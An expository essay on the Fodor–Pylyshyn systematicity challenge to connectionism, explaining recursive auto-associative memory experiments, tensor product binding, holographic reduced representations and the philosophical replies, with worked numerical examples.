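Fodor and Pylyshyn left connectionists with a dilemma. If a network has no constituents, it fails to explain systematicity. If it has constituents and its processes respond to them, then it is a symbol system that happens to run on a network, and connectionism has offered a way of implementing the classical theory instead of an alternative to it. They saw four ways forward:

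- Connectionists could continue to deny that mental representations have structure, and leave productivity and systematicity unexplained.
- They could accept structured representations but keep the idea that thoughts lead to one another by association. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this to having "the can but not the opener", because association makes no use of the structure.
- They could present networks as an account of how the brain implements symbols.
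- They could limit networks to some mental processes, such as drawing statistical inferences.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, Michael Antony (1991) argued that the dilemma is poorly supported, because the step from systematicity to a classical mind is an invalid inference to the best explanation and the case for treating the two architectures as incompatible begs the question. He still regarded systematicity as an important empirical challenge for connectionists. An inference to the best explanation depends on how well the alternatives have been compared, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's comparison was brief. They wrote that there did not seem to be any other explanations on offer, at a time when research on structured representations in networks had barely begun.

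Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already begun this research, having repeatedly tried to implement structured representations since Hinton's 1981 paper on semantic networks. Structure therefore could not be the main disagreement between the two sides. This objection corrects the history but does not escape the dilemma, because Fodor and Pylyshyn would count a successful attempt as an implementation of a classical architecture.

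### Whether implementation matters

Chater and Oaksford accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Even if a theorist can specify a mental process without mentioning the hardware, the hardware limits which processes are plausible. For example, one way to add two numbers is to subtract 1 from the second and add 1 to the first until the second reaches 0. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million rounds, but most people can find the sum in under a second. Neurons take milliseconds to fire, which leaves time for only about 100 steps in sequence, so people must use another method.

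Fodor and Pylyshyn had already answered this kind of argument by saying that the speed of a process is a matter of implementation, and that nobody knew whether neural firings were the right thing to count. Chater and Oaksford replied that the limit would exclude many methods even if it were 10 or 100 times higher. They are right about the adding example, since 10,000 steps are still far fewer than a million.

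Errors after brain damage are a better example of how implementation can matter to psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a symbol system could also resist damage if its memory registers were physically spread out. Chater and Oaksford pointed out that this would not explain why some patients read PEACH as "apricot". Damage to an arbitrary code would cause arbitrary errors, even if the code were spread over a large area. In the networks of Hinton and colleagues, words with similar meanings have similar patterns, so a damaged pattern is likely to resemble that of a related word. A classical theory could also use such a code, but psychologists would then be using facts about the implementation to explain what people say.

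Chater and Oaksford made a similar argument about everyday reasoning. Someone who sees Fred walk past the window at nine o'clock may infer that he is going to buy his newspaper. The inference fails if it is Christmas Day, if someone is mugging Fred or if he is already reading a paper. A program that works like a logical proof would have to state all such exceptions. A network that generalises between similar patterns can treat the usual outcome as a default and let new information override it, as when facts about chimpanzees and orangutans affect its estimate for gorillas. Chater and Oaksford called this example suggestive and admitted that such approaches were at an early stage. None of this explains systematicity, but it weakens the suggestion that a theory of implementation would have nothing to add.

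### What the 1986 authors had already accepted

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues included a disclaimer about semantic networks and production systems that recommended something very similar to what Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed two years later, which was to treat networks as a theory of implementation. Hinton and colleagues also wrote that advocates of distributed representations often avoid difficult issues such as constituent structure. Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that threshold units could, within the limits of finite hardware, carry out all the operations needed for a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a symbol-processing computer. The two sides therefore agreed that networks could implement symbols and that existing networks did not yet represent structure well.

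Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a theory of how networks implement symbols is neutral about how people think, much as geologists can still describe the world in terms of rocks and rivers whatever the theory of molecules. Hinton and colleagues, by contrast, expected networks to provide new basic operations for psychology.

Fodor and Pylyshyn defined the architecture of the mind as the set of basic operations and resources that it applies to its representations. If a network can retrieve a thought from a partial description in one step, that ability is part of the architecture by this definition, and so is hard for them to dismiss, even if the thoughts have constituents. They could answer that such a system is still classical, because they placed few limits on what a symbol system's basic operations may be. But then a classical theory would leave open much of what psychologists want to know, and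 psychologists would need to study the network to find out.

The dilemma also assumes that a structure useful for systematic thought must have classical constituents. In the 1986 proposal, the pattern for a whole need not contain the ordinary pattern for John, but the network is supposed to be able to recover that pattern when needed. Van Gelder and the philosopher David Chalmers later argued that such recoverable structure could be enough, and Smolensky worked out a formula for it. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder listed Smolensky's and Chalmers's models among several proposed answers to the challenge, and wrote that it had generally been unclear whether any of them met it.

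## Structure that can be recovered but is not laid out in parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that a representation of something complex must contain representations of its parts. Van Gelder (1989) denied this in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, with the slogan "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He developed the idea in an article the following year.

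### Concatenative and functional compositionality

Van Gelder defines a compositional scheme as having a set of basic items, a usually unlimited set of expressions, and a grammar that specifies which items and expressions are constituents of which others. The definition does not require expressions to take any particular physical form.

In a concatenative scheme, every copy of an expression contains a copy of each of its constituents. The formula ((P&Q)&R) contains (P&Q), which contains P. Logic, programming languages and, for the most part, natural languages work this way. A functionally compositional scheme requires only general and reliable procedures for building an expression from its constituents and recovering the constituents from the expression.

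Van Gelder's example of a scheme that is functionally compositional but not concatenative comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who assigned a number to every formula. Suppose the sign ~ ("not") has the number 3 and P has the number 5. The number for ~P is then:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

One can recover the constituents by counting how many times 2 divides 1944 (three) and how many times 3 does (five). This always works, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Yet the numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5. Van Gelder admitted that the scheme is impractical. The number for ~~P, for example, is 2³ × 3¹⁹⁴⁴, which has 929 digits.

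A compressed text file is a more practical example. Most words do not appear in the file as words, but a program can restore them all. Nobody thinks a computer with compressed files is an alternative to a symbol processor, since it expands a file before working on the text. To rival the classical theory, connectionists therefore need both functional compositionality and processes that respond to the structure of an expression while it is still encoded. Gödel numbers allow a few such processes. For example, a program can identify formulas that begin with ~ by checking that the number is divisible by 8 but not by 16. Van Gelder thought connectionists had barely begun to develop processes of this kind.

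The boundary between the two kinds of compositionality depends on what counts as containing a part. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (Lormand, 1991) discusses a drinks machine adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies. Round coins produce coffee and square coins produce tea. Red coins add milk and blue coins do not. A round red coin has two features that the machine responds to separately, but neither is a piece of the coin. Van Gelder's definition lets a constituent be a "part or feature" of the expression, so the coins could count as concatenative. Lormand requires a constituent to have its own location in space or time, so by his definition the coins have no constituents, even though the machine is systematic. He thought such a scheme could combine only a few items at once, because an object has few independent states that a machine can respond to.

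### Squeezing two vectors into one

In 1988, the computer scientist Jordan Pollack showed how a network could learn a functionally compositional code. *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* describes the network, which he named recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM). Its codes are a version of Hinton's reduced descriptions, and Pollack provided a procedure for learning them.

A RAAM has two parts. The compressor takes two vectors of k numbers each on 2k input units and turns them into one vector on k hidden units. The reconstructor turns the hidden vector back into two vectors on 2k output units. Backpropagation trains both parts together to make the output match the input, so the hidden vector has to retain enough information to rebuild both originals.

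The hidden vector is the same size as each of the original vectors, so the compressor can take it as an input again. Brandeis University's *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding* gives the example of the tree (E (F G)). The compressor combines F and G into a vector a, then combines E and a into a vector b, which represents the whole tree. To decode the tree, the reconstructor expands b into E and a, then a into F and G.

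It may seem impossible to fit two vectors into the space of one, but real numbers can hold a lot of information in their decimal places. Pollack considered the extreme case in which each vector is a single number, and showed a function that combines two numbers by alternating their binary digits. Decimal digits work in the same way. If E is 0.2, F is 0.7 and G is 0.3, then:

- F and G combine into 0.73
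- E (written as 0.20) and 0.73 combine into 0.2703

Taking alternate digits of 0.2703 gives back 0.20 and 0.73. A trained RAAM finds its own code, which need not resemble this one.

A RAAM also needs a test for whether a vector stands for a single item or for a tree, so that decoding stops at single items. Without this test, the decoder could expand 0.2 into 0.2 and 0, although E has no parts.

### Training on trees

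One of Pollack's training trees was ((D (A N)) (V (P (D N)))), where the letters stand for determiner, adjective, noun, verb and preposition. It is the structure of "the small dog slept on the mat". The compressor combines its parts in six steps:

1. A and N, for "small dog"
2. D and the result of step 1, for "the small dog"
3. D and N, for "the mat"
4. P and the result of step 3, for "on the mat"
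5. V and the result of step 4, for "slept on the mat"
6. the results of steps 2 and 5, for the whole sentence

Each step is also a training example for the reconstructor. The results of earlier steps change whenever the weights do, so the network has to learn to reproduce targets that change during training.

Pollack trained a RAAM with ten hidden units on seven trees. Phrases of the same type had similar codes, though the training procedure contained no information about phrase types. One hidden unit mainly distinguished sentences from other phrases.

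A larger RAAM learned codes for propositions such as LOVED(Mary, John), where the lover and the loved could each be any of the same four people. Pollack then trained a separate network to turn the code for LOVED(X, Y) into the code for LOVED(Y, X). The network learned from 12 of the 16 cases and got the other four right, without any explicit mechanism for finding and swapping X and Y.

### Turning active sentences into passive ones

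Four test cases are very few, but in 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers ran a larger experiment, which he also describes in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). He used active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive versions, such as "Michael is loved by John". Five choices each for the subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

In Chalmers's RAAM, each word had a local code over 13 units. The network combined three vectors at a time, so it had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. An active sentence took one compression. A passive sentence took three, because the RAAM first compressed "is loved" and "by John" separately, filling the spare position in each with an empty symbol, and then combined the results with "Michael". After training on all 250 sentences, the RAAM could encode and correctly decode each one.

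A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, learned to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive version. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. The RAAM decoded all 50 outputs as the correct passive sentences. A network trained from passive to active also got all 50 right.

An ordinary symbol program would do this by finding the two names and the verb and copying them into new positions. Chalmers argued that any classical system must extract the parts like this before it can operate on a structure. His network transformed the code for the whole sentence directly, so he concluded that it did not implement a classical procedure. It had not just memorised the training pairs either, since that would not have enabled it to transform the other 50 sentences.

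The test sentences were new only to the second network, because the RAAM had trained on all of them. The RAAM had no information about which active sentence went with which passive one, so the second network did generalise. But the experiment did not show that the system could handle a sentence the RAAM had not trained on. Chalmers had found that a RAAM trained on a random sample of the sentences had limited ability to encode and decode the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to his choice of codes for the words, and reports 100% generalisation on the same sentences with different codes.

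The choice of codes matters because a RAAM has separate weights for each input position. If "John" has its own unit in each position and never appears as an object in training, backpropagation never adjusts the weights from its object unit, because that input is always zero. If "John" and "Michael" instead share some active units, what the network learns about Michael as an object also applies to John.

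### Unpacking and association

Lormand thought networks with non-concatenative codes faced a dilemma. He imagined tiny people inside the head who reason by writing sentences on blackboards. When the boards fill up, they replace some sentences with abbreviations that have no parts. They have to expand an abbreviation before they can reason with it, so they still think in a language. Lormand believed the networks would either have to do the same or need direct links between abbreviations and have to learn about every case separately.

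Chalmers's result counts against the claim about separate learning, because a network trained on 75 examples could handle 50 further cases. Pollack's codes also weaken Lormand's assumption that packed codes are "blobs" whose form need not reflect what they mean, because similar phrases had similar codes. But Lormand was thinking of much more general rules, such as that if you want some X, and there is some in container Y, you should find container Y. This rule applies both to coffee in a cup and to tools in a hardware store. Chalmers's network learned one transformation of one type of sentence with five verbs, whereas a classical rule for passives would apply immediately to any new name or verb of the right type.

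It is also hard to tell whether a network has avoided extracting the parts. Sarah Lawrence College's lecture notes *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describe a network that took the RAAM code for a sentence and produced all its words at once. It trained on 50 encoded sentences and got every word right in 81% of 50 others. Most errors replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb. If a network can recover the words this easily, Chalmers's second network might have separated the subject, verb and object in its hidden layer before recombining them. Its perfect accuracy does not rule this out, so researchers would have to examine its hidden units.

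### New symbols

The computer scientist Robert Hadley argued that connectionist models had not matched people's ability to use a familiar word in a grammatical position where they have never met it. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, responded with a scale for how much a test differs from training. At level 0, every test sentence also occurs in training. The higher levels are:

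1. The sentence is new, but each of its words has appeared in the same position in training.
2. A word appears in a new position.
3. A word did not appear in training at all.
4. The sentence has a different depth of embedding from any in training.
5. A new word appears at a new depth.

Chalmers's test was very probably at level 1. Each word filled a given position in 25 of the 125 active sentences, so a random set of 75 would contain about 15 sentences with that word in that position.

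Niklasson and van Gelder tried to reach level 3 with a rule of logic. "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A or B", so a network should be able to turn p → (q ∨ r) into ~p ∨ (q ∨ r) and back. With four symbols, p, q, r and s, their rules allowed 288 such inferences. They trained a network on the 126 that did not contain s, and it then completed all 162 that did, in each of five runs from different starting weights. To test for Hadley's kind of generalisation, they trained it on 168 inferences in which s never appeared to the left of a connective. It then completed all 288 correctly in five runs.

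Their system trained the RAAM and the transformation network together, so the codes adapted to the task. It also needed a suitable code for the new symbol, s. They argued that nobody could use the made-up word "zork" properly without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb. They therefore used a separate RAAM to combine an arbitrary pattern for each symbol with the symbol's category. The resulting code for s marked it as a proposition, like p, q and r.

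In a simplified version of the task, the codes for formulas containing s fell between those for formulas with familiar symbols, so the network could treat s much as it treated those symbols. A distributed network generalises in the same way when it applies what it has learned about chimpanzees to gorillas. This works well if the new item resembles the old ones in the ways that matter for the task, whereas a classical rule for "A and B" applies to any proposition, whatever its code. But a classical program also has to be told that s is a proposition, so it was fair to give the network this information.

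### Larger vocabularies and deeper trees

Niklasson and van Gelder did not show success at levels 4 or 5. Greater depth is difficult for any RAAM because a vector of fixed size has to hold more information at each level. In the decimal example, combining 0.5 with 0.2703 gives 0.52070003, so recovering G depends on the eighth decimal place. Each further level of embedding doubles the number of places. Real networks spread the information over several units, but each unit still has limited precision.

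Errors can also accumulate during decoding. The reconstructor learns to expand codes produced by the compressor, but when it decodes a tree, every code it expands after the first comes from its own output. If one of these codes is slightly wrong, expanding it may make the error larger.

Pollack's RAAM with ten hidden units could represent only 32 new trees. His larger RAAM could represent many more trees than it had trained on, but not the unlimited number that linguists attribute to speakers. Voegtlin and Dominey, in *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations*, accepted that connectionist networks generally fail on new combinations of familiar constituents, and modified the RAAM to use linear units as a remedy. Pollack, Chalmers, and Niklasson and van Gelder also used tiny vocabularies in their experiments. People know tens of thousands of words and can learn a new one without retraining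 on all their old sentences.

### Chalmers's refutation argument

Chalmers also argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning must contain a mistake, whatever a RAAM can do. He first set this out in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990). The argument runs as follows:

1. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with one unit per representation cannot be compositional, and that using patterns over many units makes no relevant difference.
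2. If so, no network can be compositional.
3. But a network can implement a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can use compositional representations.
4. Their argument as stated therefore leads to a false conclusion.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's overall position allowed for such networks, but Chalmers objected that nothing in their argument exempted these networks. He compared Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who claims to have proved that life cannot arise on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, she replies that she has proved it for all the others. Unless the proof contains a reason to exempt the Earth, we should doubt its conclusion about Mars.

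Chalmers traced the mistake to the assumption that particular units always represent each concept. With fixed units, a network can only add concepts together, so it can't represent who loves whom. In a network that implements a Turing machine, a symbol can occupy different squares of the tape at different times, so no fixed units represent it. In a RAAM, the contribution of "John" to the code for a sentence depends on the word's position in the tree. Chalmers held that such movable representations make compositionality possible but do not guarantee it.

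This diagnosis is not entirely fair to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had also objected that separate features for John as subject and John as object would be unrelated. A RAAM partly avoids this problem because its compressor starts from the same vector for John in both positions. But it uses separate weights for each position, so it may still handle only one of them properly.

Lormand defended Fodor and Pylyshyn against the charge that they gave no argument about distributed networks. They had argued that a network can have a unit for one thought without having a unit for a related thought, and the same argument applies if each thought has its own group of units. But Lormand agreed that it fails when different thoughts are patterns over the same units, because any network that can represent one of the thoughts then already has the units it needs for the other. The network only has to be able to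 produce both patterns. Lormand called this a programming problem, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had given no reason to think it could not be solved.

Some commentators instead read the original argument as claiming that no system without classical constituents can be compositional, so a compositional network must implement a classical system. This reading exempts such networks, but Chalmers replied that the premise assumes what Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to prove. The premise would also make their long discussion of networks unnecessary.

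A better defence is that they were asking what explains systematicity. If a network runs a symbol program, the program explains why the network is systematic, and the excitation and inhibition between its units do not, so such a network is not a counterexample. However, this defence allows for other explanations above the level of individual units, and the way a RAAM builds its codes might provide one.

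Chalmers added that connectionism could survive even if networks had to implement symbols to be compositional, because he thought compositionality was only part of what a theory of the mind must explain. It seems relatively unimportant for perception, motor control and judgements of similarity. As an analogy, he imagined two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that they must either ignore conditioning or merely implement behaviourism. Conditioning is real, but a theory of the mind has much else to explain.

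### Exhibiting and explaining systematicity

In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that building a systematic network does not explain why people are systematic. They argued that connectionists had to show how systematicity could be a law, even though the same kind of network could equally well be wired to lack it.

Chalmers replied that a human brain wired differently might not be systematic either, and that the question is whether normal development reliably produces a systematic mind. A complete explanation would therefore identify a property that ensures any network with it is systematic, and show that networks acquire this property under a reasonable range of starting conditions and environments. He thought that connectionists had found such properties but had not yet explained how they develop.

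Even the claim about properties overstated what RAAMs can do, since one trained on a sample of Chalmers's own sentences had trouble with the others. Chalmers also acknowledged that his experiment was not a realistic account of learning, because people can learn the passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences. Niklasson and van Gelder argued that it was unclear whether humans are necessarily systematic, and cited their five successful runs as evidence that their own network was necessarily systematic. Those runs show that the result did not depend on lucky starting weights. But every run used the same architecture and a code for s designed to resemble the codes for the other symbols, so they do not show that a network would become systematic without this help.

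## Tensor products and the sum of role-filler pairs

A RAAM must learn to pack and unpack its codes, and what it learns may not carry over to structures outside its training set. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) gave a formula that needs no training and proved when a network can use it to recover every part exactly. He began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and the formula also completes Hinton's proposal for combining each filler with its role.

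### Multiplying each filler by its role

The method starts by describing a structure as a set of role-filler pairs. The string "aba", for example, has a in the first position, b in the second and a in the third. The set needs no order because the roles already specify each filler's position.

The designer then chooses a vector for each filler and each role, and multiplies each filler vector by its role vector using the outer product. The outer product of f and r, written f ⊗ r, is a grid of numbers. The number in row i and column j is the ith component of f times the jth component of r. Adding the grids for all the pairs gives the tensor product representation of the whole structure:

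T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + f_n ⊗ r_n

The outer product is the simplest case of the tensor product. In a network, each number in the grid is the activation of a binding unit, which multiplies the activation of one filler unit by that of one role unit. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, the grid needs 1,000 binding units.

Take these vectors:

- John: (1, 0)
- Mary: (0, 1)
- agent: (1, 1)
- patient: (1, −1)

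The verb would be a third filler in a third role, but two roles are enough to show who loves whom:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Mary as patient | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Mary as agent | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| John as patient | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum: Mary loves John | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The first column is (1, 1) for both thoughts. This is the sum of the vectors for John and Mary, so a network that added fillers without their roles could not distinguish the two thoughts. The second column is (1, −1) when John loves Mary and (−1, 1) when Mary loves John.

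### Recovering a filler

Recovering the filler of a role, or unbinding it, takes a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For the agent role, this vector is (½, ½), since its dot product with (1, 1) is 1 and its dot product with (1, −1) is 0. The network takes the dot product of this vector with each row of the grid:

- John loves Mary: the top row gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the bottom row gives ½ − ½ = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is John.
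- Mary loves John: the top row gives ½ − ½ = 0 and the bottom row gives ½ + ½ = 1. The result is (0, 1), which is Mary.

The vector (½, −½) recovers the patient in the same way.

Recovery is always exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The first step in the proof is to show that every role has an unbinding vector. Each role vector r_i can be split into a weighted sum of the other role vectors and a vector p at right angles to all of them. Since r_i is not a weighted sum of the others, p is not zero. The dot product of p with every other role vector is 0, and its dot product with r_i is p · p. The vector u_i = p/(p · p) therefore has a dot product of 1 with r_i and 0 with every other role vector.

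Now apply u_i to the whole grid. Each row of f_j ⊗ r_j is the role vector r_j multiplied by one component of f_j, so taking the dot product of every row with u_i gives f_j multiplied by the number r_j · u_i. Adding up all the pairs gives:

T u_i = f₁(r₁ · u_i) + … + f_n(r_n · u_i) = f_i

Every term except the ith is zero, which completes the proof. (Mathematicians call the unbinding vectors the dual basis of the roles.)

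The proof holds for any filler vectors. Chimpanzees and gorillas can have very similar vectors, which lets the network generalise from one to the other, and the network will still recover the right one. The role vectors must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many role units as roles. If agent and patient had the same vector r, the sum would be (John + Mary) ⊗ r, and the network couldn't recover who loves whom.

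### Overlapping and crowded roles

A simpler way to unbind a role is to use the role vector itself. If the roles are orthogonal, this recovers the filler up to a change of scale. If they overlap, other fillers are mixed into the result. With (1, 0) for agent and (1, 1) for patient, the rows of the matrix for "John loves Mary" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Unbinding with the agent vector gives (1, 1), an equal mixture of John and Mary. The exact unbinding vector is (1, −1), which gives (1, 0), or John.

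Overlapping roles let a network apply some of what it learns about a filler in one role to the same filler in another. The dot product of two filler-role pairs, f ⊗ r and g ⊗ s, is (f · g) × (r · s). If the roles are orthogonal, this is zero even when the fillers are identical, as with John as agent and John as patient. A unit that learns to respond to John as agent, by changing its weights in proportion to the grid, will then learn nothing about John as patient. If the roles overlap but are linearly independent, some of what it learns carries over, and the network can still recover each filler exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn had complained that separate features for John as subject and John as object would have nothing in common. With tensor products, the designer can control how much they have in common by choosing how much the roles overlap.

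A grid can also hold more roles than it has role units, but unbinding then produces errors. Smolensky analyzed the case where the role vectors are random, have length 1, and are themselves used for unbinding. With 100 role units, each other filler is mixed into the result with a weight that averages about 0.08, ignoring sign. About 13 pairs can share the grid before these weights add up to the weight of the correct filler. This estimate is pessimistic because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The number of pairs grows with the square root of the number of role units. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* notes that unbinding can be highly accurate in practice even when the roles are not independent.

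### Operating on the whole grid

A network can also transform a structure without recovering its parts. In the first example, changing the sign of the second column turns the agent vector (1, 1) into the patient vector (1, −1), and vice versa. The same change turns the grid for "John loves Mary" into the grid for "Mary loves John". It would swap the roles of any two fillers, including names the network has never processed. Chalmers's network had to learn its transformation from 75 examples, and nobody tested it on new names.

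Smolensky proved that several basic operations on symbol structures are fixed linear transformations of the roles, so a single layer of weights can perform them. Removing the first item from a string, for example, maps the second-position role to the first, the third to the second, and so on, whatever the items are. Extracting the left or right branch of a tree is another such operation.

### The cost of nesting

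In "Sue doubts that John loves Mary", the proposition "John loves Mary" is already represented by a grid of numbers. Multiplying that grid by another role vector produces a three-dimensional block of numbers, and each further level of nesting adds a dimension. With n filler units and m role units, d levels require n × m^d binding units. For 100 filler units and 10 role units, that is 1,000 units for one level, 10,000 for two and 10 million for five. A name and a proposition also require different numbers of units, which makes it awkward to let either fill the same role.

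Even some fairly simple thoughts require nesting. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a network has to represent two thoughts at once, that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally. If the network just adds the two grids, the result is still ambiguous. Multiplying each grid by its own role, such as cause or effect, before adding them removes the ambiguity and lets the network distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from the reverse, but this requires the larger block of units.

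For binary trees, Smolensky instead gave every position in the tree its own role, such as the left branch of the right branch. This avoids adding a dimension for each level, but the number of positions doubles with each level, and exact recovery requires a role unit for each position. Smolensky acknowledged the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of binding units and left open how to control it, for example by discarding some units.

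### Holographic reduced representations

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept every structure the same size by compressing the outer product with an operation called circular convolution. The name of the method refers to the related mathematics of holograms. If c and x each have n components, their outer product has n² numbers. Circular convolution adds these numbers along n diagonals, which wrap around the edges of the grid. For n = 3, the result t is:

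t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

Each of the nine products appears once in the three sums, but the network keeps only the sums. Since t is the same size as x, it can serve as a filler in a larger structure. Plate intended these vectors as a concrete form of Hinton's reduced descriptions.

To recover x, the network rearranges c into (c₀, c₂, c₁) and convolves it with t. The first component of the result is:

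(c₀² + c₁² + c₂²)x₀ + (c₀c₁ + c₀c₂ + c₁c₂)(x₁ + x₂)

If c has length 1, the first term is exactly x₀, and the second term is noise. For example, with c = (0.8, 0.6, 0), the result is x₀ + 0.48(x₁ + x₂). Plate's vectors have random components that average zero, so the noise averages zero too. But the noise stays about as large as x itself however many components the vectors have, so the cosine between the recovered vector and x is only about 0.7. Each additional pair in the same vector adds about the same amount of noise.

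Longer vectors make wrong items easier to rule out. With 512 components and three stored pairs, the noisy vector's cosine is about 0.5 with the right item and usually below 0.1 with an unrelated one. Plate therefore added a clean-up memory, which stores every item the system may need to produce and returns the one closest to the noisy vector. Identifying three pairs of items from a stock of 1,024 takes slightly under 60 bits of information, which 512 components can easily hold. The convolved vector has enough information for the system to recognise its parts, but too little to rebuild them without the clean-up memory.

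Plate represents "Mark ate the fish" as the sum of a vector for eating, the eater role convolved with Mark, and the eaten role convolved with the fish. This sum can fill the effect role in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". To find out who ate, the system can recover the effect, clean it up and then recover the eater. It can also unbind both roles in one step, which is faster but noisier. The first method works only if the clean-up memory already contains the vector for "Mark ate the fish", so the system has to store a new proposition before reliably using it as part of another. Hinton's reduced descriptions had the same limitation.

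Circular convolution also gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs. If every verb uses the same agent and patient vectors, then in nested clauses the agent of a patient has the same role code as the patient of an agent. Plate reduced the problem by giving each verb its own role vectors, and noted that some variants of convolution do preserve order.

Unlike a RAAM, Plate's method needs no training to combine new items. It suits small structures better than long lists, because each added pair increases the noise.

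### Whether the parts can be causes

Smolensky held that a tensor product representation has real constituents, and that they help explain what the network does. The vector for "John loves Mary" is a sum, and one of its terms is the vector for John as agent.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a paper first published in 1990, replied that these are not classical constituents, because they need not be present when the whole is. The worked example obscures their point, because John and Mary each have their own row. Suppose instead that John is (1, 1) and Mary is (1, −1), with the same roles as before. The activations of the four binding units, reading the top row first, are:

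- John as agent: 1, 1, 1, 1
- Mary as patient: 1, −1, −1, 1
- John loves Mary: 2, 0, 0, 2

When the network represents the whole, no unit has the activation it would have for either part alone. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, Fodor and McLaughlin inferred that because the parts are not present, they cannot cause anything, so the network's processes cannot be sensitive to them. In their view, such a vector may represent a structure without having one.

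They also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts. The activations 2, 0, 0, 2 could equally come from a filler (2, 0) in a role (1, 0) and a filler (0, 2) in a role (0, 1). Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answered that the network's wiring determines which parts matter. A classical system also needs suitable wiring to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". This is a good reply because Smolensky proved that each role has only one possible filler once the role vectors are fixed and independent, and the unbinding vectors that the rest of the network uses determine which roles those are.

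The causal objection is correct about individual units, but its conclusion does not follow. Suppose an experimenter subtracts the vector for John as agent from the binding units and adds the one for Mary as agent. The network's answer to "who loves?" changes from John to Mary, while its answer to "who is loved?" stays the same. This is good evidence that the filler of the agent role affects what the network does. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the filler has effects only after the network extracts it and makes it explicitly present. But changing the sign of one column exchanges agent and patient without extracting either.

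The objection also depends heavily on how the network arranges its activity. If the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1), the first column of the grid is a copy of the agent and the second is a copy of the patient. This is the 1986 scheme with a separate group of units for each role, in which the fillers are plainly present. A linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. Smolensky pointed out that if all the units are linear, networks using the two arrangements can behave identically, although damage and learning will affect them differently. It would be odd if John were a cause in one network but not in another that always gave the same answers.

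Aydede did not think anyone had settled whether networks without explicit constituents could do everything that structure-sensitive thought requires, but noted that Fodor and McLaughlin had given no real argument that they could not. Simple examples such as exchanging two roles show only that some of these processes are possible. For instance, a linear transformation cannot determine whether the agent and the patient are the same person, so a network would need additional mechanisms for that.

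In a longer reply, Smolensky later argued that symbol structures explain which functions the mind computes, while the activity of units explains how it computes them, and that the steps need not follow any symbolic procedure. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described this as a proposal that mental representations are vectors encoding classical trees, and maintained that it still did not work. For tensor products, at least, trees can help explain the computation even though only the units act, because the proof shows why the arithmetic on the units gives the same results as taking a filler out of its place in a tree.

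### Whether the architecture has to be systematic

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued against Smolensky that a designer could just as well wire a network to lack systematicity. Guarini quotes them as saying that one could even wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it could represent *The Last of the Mohicans*.

This is true of connectionism in general, which covers almost any network, but Guarini replied that it is not true of the tensor product architecture. If a network has vectors for John, Mary, agent and patient, and a full grid of binding units, it can form all four combinations of filler and role without an added rule that whoever can love can also be loved. Hadley similarly concluded that some connectionist architectures are systematic with the same kind of necessity as classical ones.

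The guarantee depends on the full grid. In the first worked example, removing the unit in the top row and second column would make John as agent identical to John as patient, while Mary's two patterns would still differ. Some earlier models that Smolensky analysed left out many of the possible binding units. But Aizawa's symbol machine can write "John loves Mary" and, for a similar reason, cannot write "Mary loves John". Fodor and McLaughlin's objection therefore does not favour symbols over tensor products.

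### Implementation or alternative

Guarini concluded that tensor products do not implement a classical system, because they do not contain classical constituents. Aydede drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of model, arguing that a model has a language of thought if its representations have a combinatorial structure and its processes respond to that structure. For Aydede, whether the parts are explicitly present is a detail of implementation. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity without symbols.

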